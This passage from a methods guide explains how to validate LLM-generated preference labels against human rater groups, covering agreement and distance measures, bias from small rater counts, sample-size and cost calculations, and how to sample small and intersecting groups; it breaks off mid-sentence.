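In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) proved that any two measures can rank some pair of labeling models in opposite orders, unless one score rises whenever the other does. They also compared five commercial models on rating the toxicity of online comments, counting how often a model's ratings and the human ratings led to the same decision to allow or remove a comment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on majority match, while Mistral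 Small ranked first on one distribution measure.

Whether Sonnet or Mistral matched people's decisions more often depended on something the dataset doesn't record. Its raters had to pick one answer, and some who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" might also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If none of them would have, Sonnet made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral on 6%. If 30% of them would have, Sonnet matched people on 55% and Mistral on 84%. Neither the majority nor the whole distribution is therefore a safe default for comparison, and a panel that lets people answer "both are fine" removes some of the guesswork about which labels they would accept.

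### Counting matches

Majority-match accuracy is the share of items on which the synthetic label equals the group's most common answer. A matching label gets the same credit whether the group is split 51–49 or unanimous. The measure also depends on how many people rate each item, because the majority among a few raters isn't always the group's majority. If 70% of a group prefers A to B, most raters will choose B on 22% of such items with three raters per item, and on 5% with 15. The label A would be marked wrong on those items even though it matches the group's majority.

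The average agreement rate doesn't depend on how many people rate an item. If 70% of a group prefers A, a label of A matches 70% of the group's ratings on average, whether three people rate the item or 300. But the rate doesn't measure how much of the mismatch comes from disagreement within the group.

Chance-corrected measures such as Krippendorff's alpha can mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 26 comparisons between two chatbots on which all the human raters agreed. GPT-4 matched them on 85%, yet alpha was −0.05. The people and GPT-4 each favored the same chatbot, choosing it 92% of the time, and two labelers who picked it at random at that rate would agree on about 85% of items. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessers choose each option equally often, was 0.77 on the same data.

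A panel can avoid the problem by randomizing which response appears as A. Raters then choose each letter about half the time, and alpha is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one, so 85% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.70 and alpha adds no information to the agreement rate. Elangovan and colleagues also point out that alpha assumes interchangeable raters who make random errors, whereas a labeling model tends to repeat its errors. Alpha is therefore better for measuring agreement within a group than for validating labels.

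### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose a share $p_k$ of a group gives answer $k$ and the labeling model gives it a share $q_k$. Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Total variation distance is the share of ratings that would have to change for the two distributions to match. To calculate it, take the absolute difference between the distributions' shares for each rating, add these differences, and halve the sum. Some papers, including *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), don't halve the sum, so their values run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

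Another common measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. It becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that someone chose, which happens constantly with single labels. It also changes when the two distributions trade places. In Guerdan and colleagues' toxicity study, one direction selected Sonnet and the other Mistral. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m$:

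$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}KL(p \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}KL(q \,\|\, m)$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, as used in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). Its units have no simple meaning, so total variation is easier to explain.

Neither total variation nor Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the order of the answers. On a five-point scale, a model that predicts 2 when people answer 1 scores as badly as one that predicts 5. Earth mover's distance accounts for order by counting how many steps the model's ratings would have to move to match people's ratings.

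| Rating | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Mean, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |

The means are identical, but the men's ratings cluster near the middle and the women's spread from one end of the scale to the other. The distance between the two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of men and women at or below each rating. For ratings 1 to 4, the men's shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the women's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.0, so the men's ratings would have to move one step on average to match the women's. The largest possible distance on this scale is four steps, so the similarity score is 1 − 1.0/4, or 0.75.

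The example also shows why a single label can't match a divided group. If a model has to give one rating, its highest possible similarity is 0.875 to the men, with a 2 or 3, and 0.625 to the women, with a 1, 2 or 3. The model would therefore appear to serve the women worse even if it gave the best label for them. By this measure, a 2 serves the women as well as a 1 does, though no woman gave a 2, so researchers should also check how often a label matches an answer that people gave.

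### Binary choices, ratings and rankings

With only two answers, total variation and earth mover's distance both equal the difference between the group's share for A and the model's share for A. If the model picks A, its share is 1, and the distance is one minus the agreement rate. For single labels on pairs, these two distances therefore add no information beyond the agreement rate.

Elangovan and colleagues treat "A", "B" and "tie" as unordered categories. But a tie falls between preferring A and preferring B, so it seems more natural to put it halfway and compare the distributions using earth mover's distance.

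When people rank several responses, researchers can use Kendall's tau to compare two rankings pair by pair. Four responses form six pairs. If a person ranks them A, B, C, D and the model ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Researchers can also treat the six pairs as binary choices and calculate a group's agreement rate on each, which keeps the results comparable with the rest of the panel.

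| Measure | What it leaves out | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-match accuracy | The size of the majority | Items on which the group is nearly unanimous |
| Agreement rate | How divided the group is | Single labels on pairs of responses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Whether errors are random or systematic | Agreement among a group's own members |
| Total variation | The order of the answers | Unordered answers, when the model gives shares |
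| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The order of the answers | The same, when comparing with papers that use it |
| Earth mover's distance | Whether anyone gave the model's exact answer | Ratings on a scale, and choices with ties |
| Kendall's tau | How strongly people prefer one response | Rankings of three or more responses |

### How a labeling model produces a distribution

The method that takes the least compute is to read the probabilities that the model gives to each answer as its next word. Occhipinti and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the five answer letters to add up to 1. These probabilities are usually too concentrated. In that study, instruction-tuned models had on average 27% of the maximum possible entropy, a measure of spread, compared with 92% for base models. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found next-word probabilities badly calibrated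 even for a biased coin, where the correct probabilities are known. The method also works poorly for models that reason before choosing, because their reasoning has usually settled the answer before they write the letter.

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. The samples include the model's reasoning, but the answers may hardly vary. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet judge 20 times whether one sentence followed from another, using a setting that allows a lot of randomness. On the items that divided people most, agreement among human annotators had an alpha of 0.04, while the model's agreement with itself had an alpha of 0.93.

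Researchers can also vary the prompt, for example by swapping the order of the responses or rewording the instructions. If a model always picks the response shown first, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 distribution that looks like a divided population but results from position bias. Varied answers are therefore not in themselves evidence that the model has captured human disagreement.

The last option is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions this way than through repeated sampling. But a model can report that a group is divided and still pick A every time it labels. Researchers should test the output the developer will train on. If the developer stores one choice per item, researchers can learn little about those labels from an accurate stated distribution.

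Pairwise labels may need the most caution here. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that on ambiguous items, models that compared two options were further from human label distributions than models that judged one option at a time.

Distribution measures can give vague answers good scores. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) tested models on adjective-noun phrases, and for those whose adjective can cancel the noun, giving every answer equal probability produced a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence than five of the seven models did. Similarly, when a group splits 70–30 on a pair of responses, a labeler that always says "50–50" has a total variation of 0.2, while one that always gives the correct majority answer has 0.3. The vague labeler scores better whenever the majority is smaller than 75%, although it gives no information about which response is better. A low distance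 therefore means little unless the model also does well on agreement or majority match.

### Why groups with fewer raters look worse served

Suppose a group is evenly divided between A and B, and the model correctly predicts 50%. Four members rate the item. They split 2–2 with probability 6/16, 3–1 in either direction with probability 8/16, and 4–0 in either direction with probability 2/16. The observed share is then off by 0, 0.25 or 0.5, so the expected distance is

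$$\frac{6}{16}(0) + \frac{8}{16}(0.25) + \frac{2}{16}(0.5) = 0.1875$$

The prediction is perfect but appears to be off by about 0.19. Averaging over thousands of items doesn't remove this apparent error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

| Raters per item | Expected distance for a perfect prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.10 |
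| 100 | 0.04 |

If a panel has 16 raters from the majority and four from a minority, a model that predicts both groups perfectly will seem to predict the minority less accurately, by 0.09. Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance have the same bias. The agreement rate of a single label does not have this bias because it is a simple average of matches, which is another reason to prefer it for binary labels.

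A related problem is that unreliable ratings limit how high a correlation can be. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model with people's average ratings of how safe images looked. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.138, so even a perfect model could have reached a correlation of at most 0.74 with the averages. At that reliability, the standard formula gives a maximum correlation of about 0.62 for a group with four raters per image and 0.85 for a group with 16.

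### Correcting for small numbers of raters

The simplest remedy is to equalize the number of ratings per item, either at recruitment or by averaging over random subsamples, as Occhipinti and colleagues did. But the bias still differs between groups that have the same number of ratings. With four raters and a perfect prediction, the expected distance is 0.19 for an evenly split group and 0.13 for one that splits 90–10, so the labels still appear to serve the more divided group worse. Subsampling also discards ratings that have already been paid for.

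A better remedy is to square the distance and subtract the part that comes from sampling. If $p$ is the share of $n$ raters who chose A and $q$ is the model's share, the corrected squared distance is

$$(p - q)^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

The second term estimates how much $p$ varies by chance. In the example with four raters, a 4–0 split gives 0.25, a 3–1 split gives 0, and a 2–2 split gives −0.083. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero, as they should for a perfect prediction.

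Researchers shouldn't replace negative values for single items with zero, because that would bring the bias back. The formula requires at least two raters per item. If the model's share also comes from a limited number of samples, researchers need to subtract a second term of the same form for the model. For ratings on a five-point scale, they can apply the formula to the share of people at or below each of the first four ratings and add the results.

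Researchers can check that their corrections work on a dataset with many raters. Aroyo and colleagues note that DICES has enough ratings per conversation to simulate panels of more typical sizes. For example, repeatedly drawing four of the 23 Black raters would show how much a measure changes when only the number of raters changes.

### Comparing labels with the group's own members

A group's score is easier to interpret beside a human baseline, which is how often two random members of that group agree. In the nine-to-one population, the baseline is 58% for both groups. The synthetic label agrees with members of M 70% of the time and members of N 30% of the time, so it represents M better than a random member of M would, and N much worse than a random member of N would. The baseline should come from the same group because a more divided group has a lower baseline as well as a lower best possible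 score.

As with pooled agreement, though, a label can beat this baseline just by following the majority.

To compare distributions, researchers can split each item's raters into two halves, then measure how far the first half's distribution and the model's prediction each fall from the second half's distribution. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses separate halves so that noise in the ratings doesn't inflate the estimated ceiling on achievable performance. If a model clearly beats that ceiling, the paper treats the result as a warning of leaked test data or an error in the ceiling, not as superhuman performance.

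With few raters, though, the first half predicts the second poorly. If four members of an evenly divided group form two pairs, the expected distance between the pairs is 0.375. Because two people are a small sample, a model that correctly predicts 50% is closer to the second pair than the first pair is, with an expected distance of 0.25.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much people agree. On one set of sentence pairs, alpha was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the human majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority label, which makes the model look as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, however, alpha was 1.00 among people and 0.83 between the two majority labels.

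This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the human figure is perfect only because the items were chosen for unanimity, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed too. The model's disagreement with five unanimous people on 11% of these items is more useful, since division among people is a poor explanation for those mismatches. A panel could run the same check within each stratum if it had enough raters to make unanimity by chance unlikely, since two people choosing at random between two labels would agree half the time.

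### Averages over items and groups

Suppose the model's share for A is 20 points too high on one item and 20 points too low on another. If researchers pool the items before comparing distributions, the errors cancel and the distance is 0. Calculating a distance for each item and then averaging gives 0.2, and this is the figure that measures whether the labels match the group.

Signed errors still help show the direction of a consistent bias. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* reports how much models overuse or underuse each emotion alongside the average divergence. In pairwise data, the letters A and B are arbitrary, so researchers need to calculate signed errors for a meaningful feature, such as response length. If older people choose the longer response 40% of the time and the synthetic labels mark it as preferred 65% of the time, the 25-point difference suggests that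 the labels are biased toward longer responses.

Elangovan and colleagues propose a compromise for items with only a few raters. They group items by their most common human answer, pool the ratings in each group, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each group. They acknowledge that this pooling can hide rare but severe mismatches on single items.

Binning also creates a small error. If three people toss coins on every item, 75% of the ratings in the "majority A" bin will be for A because of how the researchers sorted the items. A model that correctly predicts 50% will then have a divergence of about 0.05 instead of zero.

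An average over groups can hide a poor result in one of them, so researchers should report the worst group's figure beside the mean. However, the lowest of several estimates is, on average, below that group's true figure. If the labels' true agreement rate is 70% in each of eight groups, and each estimate has a standard error of three points, the lowest estimate will typically be about 66%. Groups with fewer raters have noisier estimates and so are more likely to come last by chance. Researchers should therefore give a confidence interval for the worst group's figure and, ideally, measure that group again with new raters and items.

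The group with the lowest agreement may just be the most divided. To distinguish bad labels from divided groups, researchers can report how far each group's agreement rate falls below the highest rate any single label could achieve. This shortfall is 40 points for N and zero for M. Researchers should use half the raters to identify the better label and the other half to measure the shortfall. If they used the same four raters for both in an evenly divided group, any label would seem to fall short by 19 points on average, even though neither answer is better.

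### When matching the majority is enough

Majority match works well when a group is nearly unanimous. If 95% of its members prefer A, a label of A is at most 0.05 away from the group's distribution, and the measures will rarely lead to different decisions. Groups are often nearly unanimous on questions with a correct answer, such as whether a calculation is right.

Comparing labels with the majority can be enough when the developer has to make a single decision and only needs to know which option more people in the group prefer. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of choosing between two models when people overwhelmingly prefer one. A single rating per item may then be adequate, because more ratings would not change the winner. In simulations of model comparisons with a fixed total number of ratings, Pandita and colleagues found that majority match was most reliable with very few ratings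 per item, while total variation usually benefited from many.

Training an assistant is usually a different case, because majority labels leave out the dissenting choices that a reward model could use to learn how evenly a group is split on a pair. If the developer wants to preserve that information, the labels have to include the share of the group that prefers each response, and the panel has to check those shares against the group's whole distribution.

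## How many people and items does each group need?

The agreement rate is the best main measure for single-choice labels, so panel size depends mostly on the smallest gap in agreement rates researchers want to detect. To detect a 10-point gap between two groups, they need about 329 judgments per group if each comes from a different person. If each person makes 50 judgments, they need roughly 23 to 71 people per group, depending on how much raters differ. Smaller gaps require many more people, and recruiting new people usually helps more than giving the same people more items.

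### Comparing two agreement rates

Suppose synthetic labels match 75% of one group's choices and 65% of another's. A small panel could easily miss this gap by chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a gap when there isn't one. By those standards, the number of independent judgments each group needs is

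$$n = \frac{\left[z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. For rates of 75% and 65%, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.648 + 0.842 \times 0.644)^2}{0.10^2} = \frac{3.285}{0.01} \approx 329$$

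*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly simpler version that gives 326. In its worked example, a model predicts a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, and detecting that gap takes about 855 people in total. Singh and colleagues calculate that detecting a larger gap, of 11 points, in how often the model recognizes actual high earners takes 1,379 people, partly because only the high earners count. Similarly, researchers who drop ties have to collect extra judgments. If 12.5% of a group's answers are ties, as among older people in HUMAINE, they have to collect 376 judgments to keep 329.

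Most panels compare more than two groups. If researchers make ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, this raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ from 1.96 to 2.81 and the required number of judgments per group from 329 to 558.

The size of the gap matters more than the correction does, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. A tolerance has the same effect. If a developer accepts gaps of up to five points and researchers want to show that the real gap is larger, Singh and colleagues' formula divides by the square of the excess over five points. A true gap of 10 points then takes about 1,300 judgments per group instead of 326. (Showing that agreement is good enough is a different test, with its own sample sizes.)

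### Fifty judgments from one person

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but each rater in a panel usually judges many items. A rater who dislikes long answers may repeatedly disagree with a labeling model that favors long ones, so a fiftieth judgment from that rater adds less information than a judgment from a new rater.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in judgments that comes from stable differences between raters. If each rater makes $m$ judgments, researchers have to multiply the sample by the design effect:

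$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 50 judgments per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so each group needs 1,135 judgments instead of 329, from about 23 raters. With a correlation of 0.20, the design effect is 10.8, and each group needs 3,553 judgments from about 71 raters.

The table gives the requirements per group for several gaps, with agreement rates centered on 70%. The last two columns are for a single comparison.

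| Gap | Independent judgments, one comparison | Independent judgments, ten comparisons | Raters making 50 judgments each, $\rho$ = 0.05 | Raters making 50 judgments each, $\rho$ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 82 | 139 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 points | 329 | 558 | 23 | 71 |
| 5 points | 1,318 | 2,235 | 91 | 285 |
| 3 points | 3,662 | 6,212 | 253 | 791 |

(The smallest numbers of raters are optimistic, because six people give a poor estimate of how much raters vary.)

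Asking each person for more judgments soon stops helping much. With a correlation of 0.20, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 92 raters if each makes 10 judgments, 71 if each makes 50, and 67 if each makes 200. The requirement never falls below 66 raters, however many judgments each person makes.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, provide some evidence about the size of this correlation. They fitted multilevel models to about 101,000 safety ratings that 252 people gave to the DICES conversations. Their simplest model, which ignores demographics, implies that stable differences between raters account for about 28% of the variation in how unsafe a conversation seems. Differences between conversations account for about 32%. (This assumes that their table exponentiates its standard deviations, as it does its other estimates, and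 the result roughly fits the explained variance they report.)

These shares apply to an underlying scale of perceived safety. For yes-or-no answers, the correlation would be about 0.18 if raters called half the conversations unsafe. Agreement with a label is probably less clustered than the ratings. A strict rater matches the label more often on unsafe replies and less often on safe ones, so the effects partly cancel. Strictness also matters less when people choose between two responses, since everyone has to pick one. A correlation of 0.20 is therefore a cautious assumption for preference labels, and researchers should replace it with an estimate from their pilot.

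### Why more items can't replace more raters

In a crossed design such as DICES-350, the choice of items also affects the result. Some raters match the labels more often than others in their group, which contributes a variance of $\sigma^2_R$. The labels also fit some items better for one group than for the other (the group-by-item effect, $\sigma^2_{GI}$). The residual noise, $\sigma^2_E$, covers everything specific to one person's reaction to one item. Some items are harder for the labeling model in every group, but this effect cancels when the groups judge the same items.

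With $R$ raters per group and $M$ items, the variance of the measured gap is

$$2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_R}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{GI}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{RM}\right]$$

Adding items shrinks the terms that contain $M$ but leaves $\sigma^2_R/R$ unchanged. Even with unlimited items, the measured gap would still depend on which $R$ people the researchers recruited.

Suppose the variances are 0.01 for raters, 0.005 for group-by-item effects and 0.16 for residual noise. These values are realistic for labels that match about 70% of choices, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.05. The table shows the smallest gap each design could detect with 80% power.

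| Raters per group | Items | Ratings per group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 10.9 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 9.1 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.9 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 5.1 points |
| 200 | 500, with 50 per person | 10,000 | 3.5 points |

Doubling the raters from 20 to 40 helps more than increasing the items tenfold, and takes 1,000 extra ratings per group instead of 9,000. For the same 10,000 ratings, the best design in the table has 200 people who each judge a different part of a large set of items, much as in DIVE. Because raters in this design don't judge every item, the last term of the formula becomes $\sigma^2_E$ divided by the number of ratings.

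DICES-350 has the opposite design. Its 23 Black and 25 White raters produced 16,800 ratings. If these ratings were independent, researchers could detect a gap of about two points in agreement with a label. With the variances above, the smallest detectable gap is about eight points. Homan and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't afford a large panel have each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one.

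If researchers only want to know how the labels perform on the items in the panel, the number of items matters less and they can drop the group-by-item term. But developers usually want to use the labels on new prompts, and a panel of 1,000 people judging ten items would be a poor design for that purpose.

### When the disagreement is on a few items

An average over all items can hide a large gap on a few of them. Suppose the labels match 75% of group M's choices on every kind of item. They also match 75% of group N's choices on nine-tenths of items, but only 45% on the rest, which are contested. N's overall agreement rate is then 72%, three points below M's. Detecting that three-point gap takes about 3,400 independent judgments per group, whereas 41 per group would be enough to detect the 30-point gap on the contested items alone.

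A random sample of items may also contain too few contested ones to study. A random sample of 50 items would contain five contested ones on average, but about 11% of such samples would contain two or fewer.

Researchers should therefore oversample items they expect to be contested. Suppose they collect 400 independent judgments per group. If contested items make up 10% of the sample, as they do in ordinary use, the standard error of the gap on those items is 10.4 points. Raising their share to half reduces the standard error to 4.7 points.

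To estimate the average gap across ordinary use, researchers then have to weight the contested items back to 10%. This raises the standard error of the overall gap from 3.1 points to 3.9, a design effect of about 1.6, because half of the judgments now count for only a tenth of the average. Oversampling makes the overall gap harder to detect, so it's worthwhile only if researchers also report the contested items separately.

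To avoid the circularity that affects clusters of raters, researchers have to identify contested items before seeing the panel's ratings, for example from a pilot with other raters. Simulated ratings could also help, even if many of the flags are wrong. If only half of the flagged items were contested, the average gap between groups on flagged items would be 15 points, and detecting it would still take only about 152 judgments per group. Mistakes in flagging don't bias the weighted average if researchers sample randomly from both the flagged and unflagged items and know what share of all items is flagged.

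### One conversation about a lynching tree

Homan and colleagues begin with a real contested item. A person told a chatbot that they should look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the person returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% (16 of 23) called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters (9 of 25).

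Each person rated the reply once, so clustering isn't a problem here. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

$$z = \frac{0.696 - 0.36}{\sqrt{\frac{0.696 \times 0.304}{23} + \frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{25}}} = \frac{0.336}{0.136} \approx 2.5$$

If researchers had chosen only this conversation in advance, a value of 2.5 would be significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.013). Calculating the standard error as if both groups had the same rate gives 2.3, which is also significant.

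But this was one of 350 conversations. If Black and White raters had identical views on all of them, researchers would still expect about five to seven gaps this large by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 350 tests requires a value of about 3.8, and this result falls short of that. To have 80% power to detect a gap between 70% and 36% on a single conversation, researchers need about 33 raters per group without the correction and 91 with it.

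Almost no panel is large enough to detect smaller gaps on single items. On the same conversation, 61% of women and 55% of men called the reply unsafe. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,060 women and 1,060 men, even without a correction.

The racial gap could still be real. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters are more sensitive to lynching because of generations of racial violence against Black Americans, which is a plausible reason to expect a gap before looking at the data. Researchers could define "conversations about racial violence" as a category in advance and test the category's average. If ten conversations showed the same gap among the same 48 people, $z$ would be about 4.8, even with an intraclass correlation of 0.18. That result would remain significant after a correction for 350 tests, though researchers would need to correct only for the number of categories.

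### How many ratings should each item have?

Datasets often have three to five ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita et al.) traces this practice to research on labeling data for training models, not for evaluating them. Five ratings are too few to estimate a group's label distribution on a single item. If the group is evenly split, the share of five raters choosing A has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 25 raters.

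In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study how many ratings it takes to distinguish a good model from a worse one. They generated artificial ratings that resembled those in seven real datasets, including toxic comments, product reviews and Arabic tweets about women. One simulated model drew its ratings from the same distribution as the human ratings. For the other, they shifted each item's average by a random amount. They then tested whether the first model was significantly closer to the human ratings.

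With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 ratings per item to separate the models by their average error. The total number of ratings needed depended heavily on the dataset and on how different the models were. For the toxic comments, 500 ratings were enough with shifts up to 0.2, but it took 2,000 with shifts up to 0.1 and 10,000 with shifts up to 0.05. Tweets about Brexit needed 100,000 ratings with shifts up to 0.1, 50 times as many as the toxic comments.

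At that level of difference, the smallest successful budget had 100 ratings per item in six of the seven datasets. Average error is a poor measure when each item has few ratings, because noise in the item's human average adds to both models' errors and can hide the difference between them. But when the researchers instead counted the items on which each model was closer to people, adding items often helped more than adding ratings. A small change in an item's average usually doesn't change which model is closer.

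Pandita and colleagues ran similar simulations for categorical answers. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result in their main comparison, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

| Ratings resembling | Majority match: total ratings | Majority match: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
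| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs: point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs: job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Extra ratings per item usually hurt majority match because they made the most common answer more stable for the worse model too, which narrowed the gap between the models. The smaller number of items also made the comparison noisier.

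Researchers shouldn't copy the designs for total variation directly. A study with 500 ratings and 80 per item covers only about six conversations. That works in a simulation because all the items come from one simple distribution, but six real conversations couldn't represent everything people ask an assistant. Researchers who want a precise estimate of total variation would also choose far fewer ratings per item than those who want only a significance test. The confidence intervals were narrowest with five to eight ratings per item in four of the five cases, and with one rating per item in the fifth.

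Both sets of simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person, so they leave out the clustering that makes real panels less precise. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds persistent raters to simulations based on DICES and the toxic comments. Accounting for these raters' habits raised the p-values, so significant results required larger budgets. Collecting more ratings per item was still efficient, especially with measures that use the whole distribution of ratings.

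Some evidence also favors using more items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items than on more labels for the same ones. Binary comparisons are the closest match to synthetic preference labels. The formula for crossed designs also supports using more items, because if the numbers of raters and ratings stay fixed, spreading the ratings over more items shrinks the group-by-item term without increasing the others.

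These findings are compatible because the number of ratings needed depends on what researchers want to measure. One or two ratings per item from each group are enough to estimate a group's average agreement rate, provided there are many items and many raters. To estimate the distribution of a group's ratings on particular items, 25 ratings per item from that group is a reasonable minimum.

A panel can collect many ratings on a few items and a few ratings on many others. Suppose each group has 25 raters who each make 44 judgments, 20 on core items that everyone rates and 24 on items from a set of 300 others. Each group then gives 25 ratings to each core item and two to each of the others, for a total of 1,100. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, this would be about enough to detect a 10-point gap in average agreement, though researchers would have to give the core items less weight if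 they were more contested than usual.

### What does a group cost?

Published timings are easier to find than pay rates. They range from about 44 seconds per image in DIVE to two minutes per conversation in DICES. Homan and colleagues report that the DICES raters' pay complied with living-wage laws, but withhold the hourly rate for privacy reasons. Lambert estimates that each label costs from one to more than ten dollars, which provides a rough check.

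Suppose raters earn $15 an hour, the recruitment platform charges a third on top, and screening and instructions take each person 15 minutes. At the resulting $20 an hour, a two-minute judgment costs about 67 cents, and screening and instructions cost $5 per person. The table gives the cost per group of detecting a 10-point gap in a single comparison.

| Judgments per rater | Raters, $\rho$ = 0.05 | Cost | Raters, $\rho$ = 0.20 | Cost |
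|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | $660 | 118 | $990 |
| 12 | 42 | $550 | 88 | $1,140 |
| 50 | 23 | $870 | 71 | $2,720 |
| 350 | 17 | $4,130 | 67 | $15,860 |

Asking each person for 350 judgments, as DICES-350 did, would cost about 16 times as much as asking for five if the correlation is 0.20. If $c_R$ is the cost of recruiting a person and $c_J$ the cost of a judgment, the cheapest number of judgments per rater is

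$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_J} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

At these prices, that is about 12 judgments for a correlation of 0.05 and five for 0.20. Five judgments are too few to tell whether someone is rating carelessly, so 10 to 20 is probably better when enough people are available. Fifty makes more sense when members of a group are hard to find.

These estimates leave out researchers' time, translation and the raters whose work fails quality checks. They may also be too low for long responses. At Lambert's prices, the 3,550 judgments from 71 people would cost $3,550 at $1 each or $35,500 at $10 each.

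The size of the gap the study needs to detect changes the budget more than any of these details. With a correlation of 0.20, five judgments per person and a correction for ten comparisons, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 200 people per group and costs about $17,000 for ten groups. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 800 people per group and cost about $67,000, and a recruitment platform may not be able to supply that many people for a small group.

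## How can a panel cover small and intersecting groups?

A recruitment platform that can't supply 800 members of a small group may still supply 50 or 100. Researchers can give the group a larger share of the panel than it has of the population, and use a multilevel model to estimate results for its intersections with other groups. Synthetic ratings can make estimates from the human ratings slightly more precise, but they help least in groups whose answers the model that generates them predicts worst. Some intersections will still have too few raters to measure.

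### Why cells run out of people

Multiplying the number of categories in each attribute gives the number of cells, as *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) sets out. Two genders, eight racial or ethnic groups, three age groups and three education levels make 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 cells. Spreading 1,000 raters evenly would put about seven in each.

A random sample of 1,000 people would not be spread evenly across groups. It would include about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, though that number could easily be 12 or 29 by chance. Dividing the 20 by gender and age leaves about three people per cell, and dividing them again by education leaves about one.

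Setting quotas on each attribute separately requires far fewer people than setting them on cells, because each person counts toward four groups at once. Suppose a panel has 800 people, balanced on gender, race, age and education. It has 400 people of each gender, 100 in each racial group, and about 267 in each age group and at each education level. Each combination of race and gender averages 50 people and each combination of race and age averages 33, but the 144 combinations of all four attributes average fewer than six. A panel of this size can measure single attributes and some pairs, but little else.

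### Dividing 1,000 raters between two groups

In the nine-to-one population, proportional allocation would recruit 900 members of M and 100 of N. Equal allocation would recruit 500 of each, which gives N five times as many raters but makes estimates for the whole population less precise. Each rater from M gets nine times the weight of a rater from N, so the population estimate depends mostly on the 500 raters from M.

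If $W_h$ is a group's share of the population and $n_h$ its number of raters, and the groups are about equally divided, the panel is as precise for the whole population as a proportional sample of

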